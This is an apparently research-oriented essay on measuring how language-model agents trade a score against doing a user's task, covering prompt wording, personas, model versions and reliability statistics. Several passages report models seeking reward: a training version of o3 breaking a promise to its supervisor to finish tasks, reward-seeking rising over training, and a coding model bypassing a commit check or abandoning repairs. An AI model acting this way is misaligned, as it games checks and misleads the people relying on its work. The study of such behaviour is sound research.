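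A prompt can also fix the indifference point somewhere other than 80. If it says that the company's payroll will fail unless the program runs tonight, an agent may refuse every offer up to 150 points in every wording because it follows a rule against letting payroll fail. If the prompt doesn't say who needs the program or how much work it takes, the agent has to supply those values itself, as in the unstable scenarios. If its point moved by the same 0.15 to 0.24 of the ladder's width, it would shift by 21 to 34 points on a ladder from 10 to 150, even in a model whose answers to the token gamble never change.

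## System prompts, personas and what the score is for

When an experimenter rewords an offer without changing its meaning, the indifference point should stay the same. The effect of a new system prompt is harder to interpret. The prompt may add text unrelated to the offer, which shouldn't move the point. It may give the model an instruction or fact that it ought to act on, which often should move it. Or it may have the model play a different character, which may have its own indifference point. If the coding agent's point rises from 80 to 110 under a new system prompt, we can't tell from the number alone which of these happened.

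### A test for system prompts

Before looking at the results, researchers should decide whether the added text gives a sensible chooser any reason to answer differently. If it doesn't, any change in the answers counts as measurement error. If it does, they should check whether the model also changes its answers to questions that the text has no bearing on. An instruction or a fact should affect only the choices it is about, while a new character should also affect others, such as how the model values a lottery or picks between two unrelated tasks.

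Before the instruction "Maximise your score" was added, the agent's indifference point was 80 + *v* − *c*, where *v* is its concern for the user's program and *c* is its dislike of effort. An agent that follows the instruction literally ignores both and switches at 80, so the new point measures obedience. The instruction also invalidates any test for reward-seeking, because an agent that seeks points may only be doing what the developer asked.

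The prompt "You are a careful engineer" mainly gives the agent a character, and its effect is hard to predict. A careful engineer might refuse to leave a program unfinished, which would raise the indifference point, or might prefer a guaranteed 70 points to a risky attempt, which would lower it. If the agent also becomes more cautious about a lottery that involves no work, the prompt has probably changed its general attitude to risk. "Check your work before you submit it" would be a useful comparison because it specifies one of the engineer's habits without the character.

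"Scores are not recorded" states a fact about consequences. Suppose *k* is how much one point matters to the agent, and *V* and *C* are how much the program and the effort matter on the same scale. Then

indifference point = 80 + (*V* − *C*) / *k*

If the agent wants a recorded score and believes the sentence, *k* falls to nearly zero. An agent that cares more about the program than the effort will then turn down every offer, and one with the opposite priorities will stop for 10 points, so in both cases the indifference point is no longer on the ladder. An agent that never cared about points will act as it did before. This prompt therefore gives more evidence about motive than the other two.

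Telling a model what the grader prefers works only if the model believes it. Højmark and colleagues show transcripts in which models believed a stated grader preference was a trap and sided with the developer or user instead. Beliefs that the researchers instilled by training had a large effect. One late training version of o3 broke a promise to its supervisor in order to finish a task in 87% of runs when its training documents described a grader that rewards finishing. The rate was 9% when the documents described a grader that rewards honesty.

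An experimenter can look for disbelief in the model's written reasoning. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) does this for prompts in which a user claims to be one of the model's graders. A second model reads the reasoning and records separately whether the text mentions the grader, gives the grader as a reason to comply, or expresses suspicion of a test. The same three labels would suit the statement "scores are not recorded", although a model can have doubts it doesn't write down.

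### Who receives the tokens

In the token gamble by Mikaelson and colleagues, the model chooses between a sure amount and a 50% chance of 20 tokens. They varied whether it chose for itself, for a person or for another AI system. In the last two cases, it had to estimate what the other party would want. The table gives the indifference points, in tokens, for six of the nine models.

| Model | For itself | For a person | For another AI |
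|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | 9.86 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |

The other three models, like GPT-5.6 Sol, showed no reliable difference between beneficiaries.

Kimi K3's indifference point drops the most, by 1.8 tokens, but this isn't necessarily instability. A change of beneficiary is a reason to choose differently, because people tend to dislike risk and a model deciding for a person should take that into account. GPT-5.6 Sol's indifference point is steadier, but Kimi K3 might serve a cautious user better. Among the models that distinguish themselves from other AI systems, Opus 5 is more careful with its own tokens than with another system's, while Kimi K3 and Llama 4 Maverick are less careful with their own.

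A score-or-task prompt should therefore specify whose points they are. In that example, Kimi K3's drop would correspond to about 15 points if caution grows with the average payoff. It would correspond to about 7 if caution grows with the spread of outcomes, because an 80% chance of 100 points has a narrower spread relative to its average payoff. Neither figure accounts for effort, which the token gamble doesn't involve.

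### What the tokens buy

The researchers then kept the same gamble but told the model what its final number of tokens would determine. In one version, more tokens meant more processor cores for the recipient. In another, they meant stronger steering, an adjustment to the recipient's internal activity that would make its future answers more helpful and aligned. A human recipient got $10 per token. The researchers made no real effort in the prompts to convince the models that anyone would deliver these things.

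Cores or steering made six of the nine models reliably more cautious in at least one condition. Opus 5 moved the most. When it chose for itself, its indifference point fell by about 0.5 tokens for cores and 1.1 for steering. Most of the reliable shifts in the other five were under half a token. Gemini 3.8 Flash responded only to money for a person, and GPT-5.6 Sol didn't respond to anything.

People also tend to be more cautious when the stakes are real, so these models may have treated the tokens as more consequential, or each extra core may just have been less useful to them.

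The results can't show how much any model wants tokens. A model that values each token at *k* compares *k* × *s* with *k* × 10, and *k* cancels, so the indifference point is 10 even if tokens are worth almost nothing to it. In the score-or-task offer, *k* doesn't cancel. If *V* − *C* is 30, the indifference point is 110 when *k* is 1, 95 when *k* is 2 and 140 when *k* is 0.5. A model that ignores what tokens are for in a gamble could therefore still be very sensitive to what a score is for when the alternative is a task.

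A score with no stated purpose isn't neutral, because the model has to assume something about what it's for. Tagliabue and Dung, for example, didn't tell the Claude models in their letter-room experiment what the coins were for. In some runs a model repeatedly entered and left the room that gave the most coins without reading anything, and in one run Claude Opus 4 stopped entering rooms to avoid collecting coins for their own sake. Different assumptions about the coins may partly explain why Opus 4 mostly kept to its favourite theme while Claude Sonnet 4 followed the rewards.

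### A grading rule that changed the effort

The closest published result to a trade-off between score and effort comes from an experiment on cheating. The researchers tested Qwen3-Coder-30B, an open model that doesn't reason before it acts. They gave it a Python package with 10, 51 or 258 type errors (mostly missing or mismatched descriptions of data). The model had to install a check that blocks any commit (saved change) while errors remain, then fix the errors and commit. It made 100 attempts at each error count.

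| Errors in the package | Attempts that quit without committing | Of those, attempts with no repairs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 58 | 1 |
| 51 | 64 | 50 |
| 258 | 76 | 71 |

More errors led the model to give up sooner, after a median of 17 steps with 258 errors compared with 56 steps with 10. They didn't detectably increase cheating, such as bypassing the check, though the experiment could have missed an increase of less than about 19 percentage points.

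The researchers then added a paragraph about grading to the 258-error task, though they never gave any credit. Without any mention of grading, 2 attempts in 100 had begun repairs that the type checker confirmed. That number was 1 when the researchers promised full credit for a clean commit and nothing for partial fixes, and 41 when they promised credit in proportion to the errors fixed. None of the 41 finished the job, partly because of a limit of 100 steps. The number of workarounds was 12 under both grading rules.

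Both paragraphs mention grading, so the presence of a grader alone can't explain the jump from 1 to 41. A model that wanted a high score but was averse to effort would also show this jump. With a 1% chance of fixing all 258 errors, its expected score for attempting the whole job is 1 point out of 100 under the all-or-nothing rule, while fixing half of them earns 50 under proportional credit.

But an agent with no interest in credit could also infer from the paragraph that partial fixes are useful to the user, having assumed they weren't. Under the test above, the grading rule is a fact that gives at least two reasons to work harder, and only one of them concerns the score. To separate them, a third version could include a statement that the team will use any partial fixes, with no mention of credit. If about 40 attempts still began repairs, the score would have added little.

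The model's own words don't help explain why it did less work in the all-or-nothing attempts. It mentioned grading in 19 of those attempts and in 7 of the proportional-credit ones.

The experiment also has no indifference point, because it compared two rules and didn't vary the size of an offer. Offering several sizes of guaranteed score for stopping at once would make it possible to find one. The result suggests that a single sentence about how the score works can matter more than a large change in the amount of work, at least for one small model and one wording of each rule.

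### Irrelevant text and coherent answers

Tagliabue and Dung also tested the effect of text that gives no reason to answer differently. They adapted a 42-statement questionnaire on psychological wellbeing, which covers topics such as autonomy and purpose in life, and had four models rate their agreement with each statement. They presented each statement in a new conversation and ran the whole questionnaire about 20 times per condition. Total scores can range from 42 to 294.

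| Addition to the prompt | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 178 | 170 | 210 |
| Answer inside a code block | 204 | 191 | 213 |
| End sentences with a mathematical symbol | 194 | 172 | 194 |
| Rate an unrelated dialogue first | 199 | 202 | 253 |
| System prompt: you dislike cats | 195 | 198 | 236 |

Opus 4's totals had a standard deviation of less than 5 within each condition, so asking for a code block moved its total by more than five standard deviations. The system prompt about cats should affect only answers about cats, but it raised Sonnet 4's rating of its own life by 28 points.

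The answers within each condition were still consistent with one another, even though no conversation had access to the others and half the statements were phrased in reverse. Tagliabue and Dung compare this to a radio dial that jumps from one complete station to another at a slight touch. If that is right, a model can do very well on both repeated runs and internal consistency checks even when an irrelevant formatting request determines the result.

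A model that answered every statement with a neutral 4 out of 7 would score 168 and pass the consistency check perfectly. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 started close to 168, so the additions may have shifted their scores by making them less guarded, without giving them a different set of attitudes. This wouldn't explain the shift in Sonnet 3.7, which started at 210.

These are self-ratings by older models, which didn't have to trade one thing for another. But arithmetic alone can't determine the answer to the score-or-task offer, and in that respect the offer is more like the questionnaire than the token gamble.

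### The same game in other settings

In the Federal Reserve working paper *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) changed the role, character and setting of a single economic game. Player A decides what share of a sum of money to offer Player B. If B refuses, A keeps everything, so a purely selfish A offers nothing. The trade is between the player's own money and someone else's, so it involves no work, and the model names an amount, so there is no ladder.

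The table gives the average share offered by five open models, as implied by the paper's regressions.

| Model | Advising Player A | Playing, first person | Playing, third person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1% | 16% | 44% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6% | 29% | 51% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1% | 46% | 45% |
| Phi 4 | 52% | 54% | 45% |
| Gemma 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

An adviser has a duty to the client that a player doesn't have, so it is defensible for a model to offer less when advising than when playing. The gap between the two ways of playing is harder to defend, and it resembles the first-person shifts in the price of a wait. The first-person prompt makes the user the other player, but it would be odd for an assistant to offer its user less than a stranger.

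Cook and colleagues then gave the models 60 fictional characters, each with an age, an occupation, a home town and a short biography. The choice of character explained 65% to 69% of the variation in Gemma 3's offers and less than 6% in each of the other six models. Gemma 3 offered nothing without a character but often offered something with one. Its average offer also changed by about 18% of the pot depending on whether the same description appeared in the system prompt or the user's message. Although the description sets a character, its position is no reason to be more generous, so the change caused by position is noise.

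Changing the setting had a more consistent effect. The researchers presented the same payoffs as a currency trade, in which a trader can offer an institutional buyer a discount and loses nothing if the buyer refuses. Offers fell towards zero, and reached it for both Llama 4 models. The new setting changes the decision as well as the wording, because someone who would share a windfall with another person has no reason to give an institution a discount.

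The models' reasoning suggests that recall may also have caused some of their apparent generosity. In the original version, they often recognised a famous experiment and cited what people usually do in it. The currency version made this less likely. A score offered in place of work could prompt similar recall if a model associates such offers with safety tests.

### Whose indifference point is it?

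Suppose the agent switches at 80 under a plain system prompt and at 110 when told to act as a careful engineer. On one view, each number belongs to a character, and the model has no indifference point of its own. Language models can play characters with opposite tastes, and the default assistant is another character, the one that training has made usual. Some philosophers go further and argue that each conversation creates a separate individual. Tagliabue and Dung note that abrupt jumps between coherent patterns of answers could support this, but only for someone who already thinks psychology defines an individual.

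The opposing view is that a tendency that appears under any common system prompt is a property of the model, because the same weights produce every character and developers train and release those weights. A developer who finds that one character abandons its work for a few points can't dismiss this as a flaw in the character alone, because any customer can write a prompt that produces the same behavior.

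Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, found a pattern of internal activity in two open models that predicts which of two tasks the default assistant will choose. They then tested the pattern on other characters. An "evil" character's preferences had a correlation of −0.15 with the assistant's, but the pattern still predicted them, with a correlation of 0.24. In Gemma 3 27B, they could also control the choice by adding the pattern to the model's activity on the text of one task and subtracting it on the text of the other. Across six characters, swapping which task got the addition and which got the subtraction moved the share of choices for a given task from about 5% to about 95%.

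The characters therefore share some machinery. They also aren't simply complying with their descriptions, since the push could make a character choose a task that conflicted with its description. But Gilg and colleagues found no sign that the characters share an underlying set of preferences. The characters may also share less machinery in larger models. In Qwen 3.5 122B, the push didn't work, and the pattern didn't carry over between the default assistant and a version the researchers had trained to be sadistic.

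Personas can rank different options highly even though they share a mechanism for ranking them. On this evidence, an indifference point describes a model together with its system prompt. A company that uses one fixed prompt needs only the indifference point measured with that prompt, but anyone who claims that a model itself wants reward should show that the interest in the score persists when the persona changes.

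An experimenter needs more than one description of a character to attribute a shift in the indifference point to that character. If three neutral prompts give indifference points of 78, 80 and 84, and three descriptions of a careful engineer give 95, 108 and 112, the engineer persona probably does raise the indifference point. If the three descriptions instead give 70, 95 and 125, most of the difference comes from the wording, and the experimenter can't yet say what a careful engineer would accept.

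## Checkpoints and new model releases

Suppose the coding agent's indifference point was 80 in March and is 65 in June. Unlike a shift caused by rewording the offer, this one may reflect a real change in the model. Developers retrain models to change them, and researchers who measure the point at intervals usually want to detect those changes. Treating every difference between versions as measurement error would be a mistake, but the point can also move when the model hasn't changed.

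### Three kinds of comparison

A developer can compare successive checkpoints of one training run. Neighbouring checkpoints share nearly all their history, so a real shift between them must come from the training in between. With enough checkpoints, the developer can also look for a trend, as Højmark and colleagues did when they found that reward-seeking increased over o3's training run. Another training seed might give a different trend.

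Outsiders can usually compare only successive releases under one name, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The developer may have changed the training data, model size and default settings between releases, so a shift in indifference points can show that the releases differ but not which change caused it.

A shift in indifference points is hardest to interpret when the provider has announced no change to the endpoint, the address programs send requests to. The researcher then doesn't know whether there are two versions to compare. The provider may have altered the weights, the safety filters or the serving software, or something may have broken. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) cites routing errors that affected up to 16% of requests to an unchanged endpoint.

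Even a dated model name can refer to more than one configuration. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, sent the same request 11,600 times to each of six OpenAI model names between March and May 2026. Each reply came with a code for the configuration that produced it. Replies from gpt-4o-2024-08-06 carried 129 different codes, and the most common one appeared in only 10.2% of replies.

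A new code may reflect only a change of hardware or software that leaves behaviour the same. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, tracked the output itself by sending the letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour and recording the probabilities of the first token of the reply. They flagged 37 suspected changes, but none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints, which included the same dated GPT-4o from June to December 2025. The two studies cover different months, but they suggest that configurations change far more often than behaviour.

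### Separating a change from an error

To find out whether a shift is real, the researcher should test both versions with the same wordings and compare the results for each wording. In an invented example, the old version has the five indifference points used earlier to illustrate the effect of wording.

| Wording | Old version | New version | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62 | 51 | 11 |
| B | 71 | 52 | 19 |
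| C | 80 | 66 | 14 |
| D | 88 | 71 | 17 |
| E | 99 | 85 | 14 |
| Average | 80 | 65 | 15 |

The points differ a lot between wordings, but the drops are all similar. The average drop of 15 has a standard error of about 1.4, so the point has almost certainly fallen. If the researcher had used five wordings on the old version and five unrelated ones on the new version, the same average drop would have a standard error of about 9 and could easily be due to chance.

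The drops could also average 15 but vary widely between wordings, for example −10, 40, 5, 35 and 5. The new version would then mainly be responding differently to the wordings, and the average would be weak evidence that it had changed how it trades points against the task.

The researcher also needs to measure each version more than once, preferably on different days. Repeat measurements of the same version should be about equal, and a shift between versions has to be larger than the differences between these repeats to count as a real change.

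A comprehension check is necessary because a model that misreads the offer will appear to have changed its preferences. The researcher could tell both versions that only the score matters, not effort, and that the chance of success is 80%. Both should then switch at 80. If only one does, the researcher can't yet compare how the two versions answered the original offer.

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, applied much of this procedure to two small open models. Kaplan tested, for example, whether a model would accept being shut down or would turn down resources its task didn't need, using 30 questions of each kind in six paraphrases. None of the tests used offers of varying size. Two samples from the same model showed no difference, as expected. Kaplan then fine-tuned the models on medical advice, varying the share that was subtly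 harmful, to check that the tests could detect a change of known strength. When the tests showed no change, Kaplan calculated how large a change they could have missed.

One of the two models, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason before it answers. With reasoning on, training on data that was up to three-quarters harmful left its answers indistinguishable from those of a version trained only on correct advice. With reasoning off, answers from the same weights shifted steadily as the harmful share grew. A researcher who tests both versions of an agent with reasoning on might therefore find a stable indifference point and miss a change that appears once a customer turns reasoning off to save money. Both versions have to be tested with the same reasoning setting, and it is safer to compare them once with reasoning on and once with it off.

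### The same point with a steeper slope

Suppose both versions of the agent have an indifference point of 80, but the slope has risen from 0.06 to 0.3 logits per point.

| Offer | Old version takes the points | New version takes the points |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 23% | 0.2% |
| 80 | 50% | 50% |
| 100 | 77% | 99.8% |

Both versions of the agent trade points against the task at the same rate, but the old version abandons the user's program for 60 points in almost a quarter of runs, while the new version almost never does. A report that gave only the indifference point would not show this improvement.

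Choices depend on the difference in value between the options divided by the amount of randomness. The slope would rise fivefold if the agent valued both the points and the task five times as much, or if it valued them as before and chose with a fifth of the randomness. The data therefore don't support the conclusion that the new version values points more. A lower sampling temperature also steepens the curve, so the researcher should first check that the settings haven't changed.

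A steeper slope can also make the indifference point appear to move. With the slopes from the earlier wording example, a wording that adds 0.6 logits would give 70 for the old version and 78 for the new one. An experimenter who used only that wording would report that the agent now needs 8 more points to stop, when the only change is that the wording has less influence. Testing wordings that push in opposite directions would reveal this, because the measured point would rise under some and fall under others.

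### Risk-taking across GPT generations

This problem affects *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study of four OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1. Each model played 30 sessions of a 90-round gambling game. In each round, the model chose between a sure number of points and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. The instructions were to maximise points, and neither option involved any work.

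The researchers estimated loss aversion, which is how much more a loss counts than a gain of the same size. A score of 1 means the two count equally. The score fell from 2.72 for GPT-3.5 to 0.57 for GPT-4.1. If value rises in proportion to points, GPT-3.5 would risk losing 40 points only for a chance to win at least 109, while GPT-4.1 would take the same risk for a chance to win 23. Newer models also generally gambled more often, though GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were about equal. GPT-4.1 gambled in close to 55% of rounds, which is the share in which gambling had the higher expected value.

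The slope of the choice curve also rose with every generation, which could explain some of the fall from 2.72. The researchers' choice rule allows for a general pull towards or away from gambling in some rounds, but not in those that mix gains with losses, which are the most informative about loss aversion. In those rounds, a constant pull towards the sure option would look like loss aversion, and its effect would shrink as the curve steepened.

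However, a shrinking bias can't take the score below 1. Wang and colleagues suggest that newer models rely more on calculating expected value, but a model that did only that would score exactly 1. The 0.57 is close to 0.5, the lowest value their fitting procedure allowed, so it is better read as "well below 1" than as a precise estimate.

The four models clearly behave differently in this game, but it is less clear that the differences form a trend that will continue, because the 120 sessions come from only four models. The certainty equivalents that Mikaelson and colleagues measured also moved closer to expected value from GPT-4 to GPT-5.6, which supports part of the pattern. An agent's indifference point between a score and a task could still move either way, since neither game gave the models work to avoid or a user to disappoint.

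### Interest rates from release to release

Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026) come closer to the full procedure in *EconEvals*. They had 16 models choose for a user between $100 now and a larger sum after one month, six months, one year or five years. They put every offer to each model 20 times at its default settings, reversing the order of the options half the time, and found the annual interest rate that best fitted all the choices. A high rate means that the model chose to wait only when the later sum was much larger. The table gives the results for seven models, all of which now have successors.

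| Model | Overall rate | One month | One year | Reliability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.4% | 12.2% | 9.9% | 0.80 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 6.9% | 12.1% | 6.1% | 0.87 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 6.8% | 6.6% | 5.7% | 0.91 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.4% | 6.8% | 5.3% | 0.95 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 11.3% | 24.8% | 12.0% | 0.84 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.1% | 5.8% | 3.3% | 0.94 |
| GPT-5 | 4.9% | 5.4% | 4.7% | 0.98 |

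The reliability score measures how close a model's choices come to switching cleanly at a single interest rate, so it is more like a measure of slope than of repeatability.

Between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the overall rate fell from 11.4% to 6.8%, and the indifference point for a one-year wait dropped from about $110 to about $106. A difference in understanding can't easily explain this, because when the prompt stated which interest rate the user wanted, the older model chose correctly 97% of the time and the newer one 99%. The reliability score rose, so the choice curve probably became less noisy.

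The evidence on wording is thinner. Fish and colleagues added 36 different user names to the prompt for six of the newer models. The choice of model explained 97.9% of the variation in the rates, and the names had no significant effect. But adding a name doesn't change the wording of the offer, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wasn't among the six. The drop is probably a real difference between the releases under this prompt. Testing paraphrases of the offer on both models would show whether it is as large under other wordings.

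Comparing only overall rates can also miss a change between versions. Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude 4.5 Sonnet have almost the same overall rate, but the newer model's rate for a one-month wait is about half the older one's.

Newer releases aren't always more patient or more consistent. The interest rate doubled from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro Preview, and the reliability score fell. In one answer, the newer Gemini turned down $105 in a month, partly because tracking a future payment was more trouble than the extra $5 was worth to most users. That reason concerns hassle rather than patience, so "interest rate" may be a misleading name for what changed.

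### Opinion ratings across GPT-3.5 releases

*Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?* (Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour, 2025), an older study, shows why the comprehension check matters. Three releases of GPT-3.5-Turbo, from June 2023 to January 2024, rated how harmful various claims might be to particular groups. The models answered as men, as women or with no stated gender. The study has no indifference points because the models made no trade-offs.

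With no stated gender, the average rating of claims about Black Americans rose by 1.21 points between the first release and the last, and the average for claims about illegal immigration rose by 1.82. Some of this shift probably reflects a change in how the model used the scale rather than a change in its views, because ratings of harmless statements that were obviously true or false, such as "A circle is round", also rose by 0.55. Subtracting 0.55 from the other figures would be too simple a correction, because ratings of the harmless statements start near the bottom of the scale and ratings of the other claims may not.

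Neumann and colleagues treat instability between minor updates as a defect, which makes sense for a company that wants to replace a survey with a model. A researcher studying how training changes a model could instead report the same shift as a finding.

### A reversal at a GPT-4o endpoint

*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (Liu, 2026) reports a silent change in a test of GPT-4o as a judge. An agent solved tasks using one of 11 short instructions, such as "Solve step by step". GPT-4o compared each answer with one written under a fixed instruction, and the agent then used winning instructions more often. The main measure, coupling, is how much training on one kind of task changes the agent's final habits on another. Zero means no effect, and Liu calls anything above 0.5 strong.

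In May 2026, eight runs of gpt-4o-2024-08-06 gave an average coupling of 1.18, ranging from 0.74 to 1.74. In June, Liu repeated the protocol with the same dated model name, and coupling was zero in all eight runs. Liu calls a silent model update "the only plausible explanation".

A fault or a model substitution at api2d could also explain the change. Both batches went through api2d, a proxy service that passes requests on to the model, and such services don't always deliver the model they advertise. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 endpoints from three popular resellers, and 11 failed a check of the model's identity. On 27 June, Liu ran the test again through a different service, DMXAPI, and strong coupling returned in all ten runs. If OpenAI had updated the model, it must have reversed the update within weeks, or the update never reached DMXAPI. A problem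 at api2d would be a simpler explanation. Liu describes the DMXAPI result in one passage as a replication on the official service, but states in another that nobody attempted one.

The zeros also look suspicious. The agent chooses its instructions at random, so two training runs should end up slightly different even if the judge has no preferences. The coupling would be exactly zero if no usable verdict ever reached the agent and its habits never changed. In a separate calibration test, Liu discarded GPT-4o data that showed no preference among the instructions and zero accuracy, calling it an artefact.

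Results from another judge fit this account. With a Qwen model as judge, about 25 of 30 runs gave zero, but the overall average was 0.187, so the other five must have averaged about 1.1. A judge with weaker preferences should produce scores in between, so this all-or-nothing pattern is more like what a connection that sometimes fails would produce.

Liu's statistical test gives odds of less than 1 in 10,000 that chance alone produced the difference between May and June. That rules out ordinary variation between runs but not an outage, which could affect all eight June runs at once. An update might also have caused the failure by changing the format of GPT-4o's replies so that Liu's software couldn't read them. That would be a change in the model but not in its preferences. Liu could have checked whether the judge was working at all by including a few pairs of answers in which one was obviously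 better.

A similar failure could ruin a score-or-task experiment. If the software recorded every lost reply as a decision to do the task, a broken connection would make the agent appear to prefer the task to any number of points.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) has better evidence of a change because it includes a comparison model. In August 2025, soon after ChatGPT-5 launched, the original run of the SpiralBench benchmark tested it through its API and found about ten times as much negative behaviour as positive. A test in October found roughly the reverse. Results for ChatGPT-4o were about the same both times, so a general difference in procedure is unlikely to explain the change. The two tests might still have used different reasoning settings, which would affect only ChatGPT-5.

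### How long a published point holds

If a researcher keeps a copy of an open model's weights and runs it with the same software and settings, its indifference point for a given prompt should stay the same indefinitely. The indifference point is more likely to change if someone else hosts the model. Chauvin and colleagues found 37 suspected changes, 34 of which affected open models on commercial services.

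Across all their endpoints, they found 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year. If that rate were constant, about half of all endpoints would change within ten months. The rate varied widely between providers, from 2.2 changes a year at Fireworks to none at OpenAI. Many of these changes may not move an indifference point. Liu suggests a shelf life of about four weeks, but this estimate comes from the disputed GPT-4o result and shouldn't be treated as a general rule.

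For a hosted model, a published indifference point describes how the endpoint behaved on the test dates. Anyone who wants to rely on it months later should first rerun a few of the original wordings near that point, along with the comprehension check. A new release needs testing with the full set of wordings, even if it keeps the old name.

Some measurements can't be repeated because the model is no longer available. Google retired Gemini 1.5 Pro before Fish and colleagues could run their comprehension test on it, so nobody can find out whether its implied interest rate of 7.4% reflected a preference or a misunderstanding.

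## How reliable a point has to be

A drop in the indifference point from 80 to 65 is evidence of a change only if measurement error rarely produces a drop that large. Psychologists have the same problem when a patient's questionnaire score drops from one visit to the next, and the statistics they use also work for language models. The researcher first has to decide which differences count as error.

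### Measuring the same thing twice

Test-retest reliability is how closely results agree when the same subjects take the same test twice. Parallel-forms reliability is how closely results agree between two versions of a test that should be equivalent. For a model with fixed weights, running the same prompt again is a retest, and a set of paraphrases is a set of parallel forms. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a review of psychological testing on language models, found that answers to the items within one personality test often agree well, but parallel-forms reliability tends to be low because models are sensitive to the prompt.

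Both are ways to estimate reliability, the share of the variation in a measurement that reflects real differences:

reliability = σ²(real) / (σ²(real) + σ²(error))

Here σ² is a variance, the square of a standard deviation. An ordinary correlation between two rounds can overstate reliability. Suppose three models have these indifference points under two wordings of the score-or-task offer:

| Model | Wording 1 | Wording 2 |
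|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 75 |
| B | 75 | 90 |
| C | 90 | 105 |

The correlation is 1, although every point moved by 15. Model B's point is below the score maximiser's 80 under one wording and above it under the other.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) can count such a shift as error. It has two main versions:

consistency = σ²(model) / (σ²(model) + σ²(rest))

absolute agreement = σ²(model) / (σ²(model) + σ²(wording) + σ²(rest))

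The wording term is the shift that all the models share, and the rest is everything that affects them differently, including sampling noise. In the example, the variances are 225 for models, 112.5 for wording and 0 for the rest, so consistency is 1 and absolute agreement is 0.67. Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend calculating both, because a gap between them indicates a systematic shift. If a paper reports only "the ICC", readers can't tell whether there was such a shift. Qin, Nelson and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing test–retest reliability of patient-reported outcome measures using intraclass correlation coefficients*, found no consensus on which formula to use for a retest.

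Averaging several measurements raises reliability. If one measurement has reliability ρ, the average of K equivalent ones has

ρ(K) = Kρ / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

The Spearman–Brown formula shows that an average can be reliable even when the individual measurements aren't. *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States?* (Krzemińska, Butkiewicz and Komkowska, 2026) had three models rate callers' states of mind from call-centre conversations. Only 31 of 213 measures met the paper's reliability criteria, and some were stable as averages but too unstable to interpret for a single conversation.

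### The usual bands

Many researchers describe an ICC below 0.5 as poor, from 0.5 to 0.75 as moderate, from 0.75 to 0.9 as good and above 0.9 as excellent. These bands are conventions, and other fields use different ones. *Treatment and Management of Anaplastic Thyroid Carcinoma*, a review of medical guidelines, counts anything above 0.74 as excellent and 0.45 as fair. Yagubyan puts the upper limit of "poor to moderate" at 0.60. None of these cut-offs is based on how much error it would take to change a particular conclusion.

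A reliability coefficient calculated across models also depends on which models the researcher includes. Suppose a single measurement is typically off by 13 points. If the models' true indifference points have a standard deviation of 40, reliability is about 0.9. If their standard deviation is 5, reliability is about 0.13, even though each measurement is just as imprecise.

*DERELAB* (2026), a test of reasoning about rules with exceptions, reports an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.949 for eight models across 20 random draws of questions. That is good evidence that the test separates those models. The ICC doesn't measure the error in any one model's score, and it would probably be lower for eight models of nearly equal ability.

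The same thing can happen with people. *Using the grip strength effort task to measure reward processing dysfunction* measured how often people chose a hard physical task for a high reward. The ICC was 0.71 for all 42 participants, but 0.85 for those with depression and 0.57 for those with schizophrenia. The groups were so small that chance could explain the difference, which is another reason not to treat a coefficient as a fixed property of a test.

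Small samples are a bigger problem in research on language models, where a study may include only a handful of models. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) estimated the reliability of a combined safety score from five models and got 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88, so the score could be anything from useless to good.

*How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, 2026) reports the most relevant coefficient. Hung used five instruments to ask eight models about 15 outcomes, such as shutdown, repetitive work and human oversight. Two instruments measured where a model switched between game points and an outcome as the outcome became more severe. The others were a forced choice, a request for an exchange rate and a request to predict a coming choice. Three models, including Claude Opus 4.8, gave too few usable answers for the main analysis.

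For the remaining five, the reliability of a model's profile across the 15 outcomes was 0.35 with five instruments and five repeats of each, and 0.05 with one instrument and one repeat. Doubling the repeats would raise the 0.35 only to 0.38, while doubling the instruments would raise it to 0.52. Reaching 0.80 would take about 38 instruments.

That number shouldn't be read as the number of paraphrases an experimenter needs. Hung's instruments used different questions, and the two that measured switch points correlated fairly well (0.86). The five models also had similar profiles, with correlations between 0.62 and 0.95, so there was little real difference to detect. The result is a strong reason not to use one instrument to tell similar models apart, but it doesn't measure the error in a single model's switch point.

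Some studies have too few models to compare, so they give one model many personas and treat the answers as a population. As Ye and colleagues explain, reliability then describes how consistently a test measures the varied answers of that one model. Reliability could be high because the personas differ widely, even if the model's indifference point under its usual system prompt were unstable.

### How people compare

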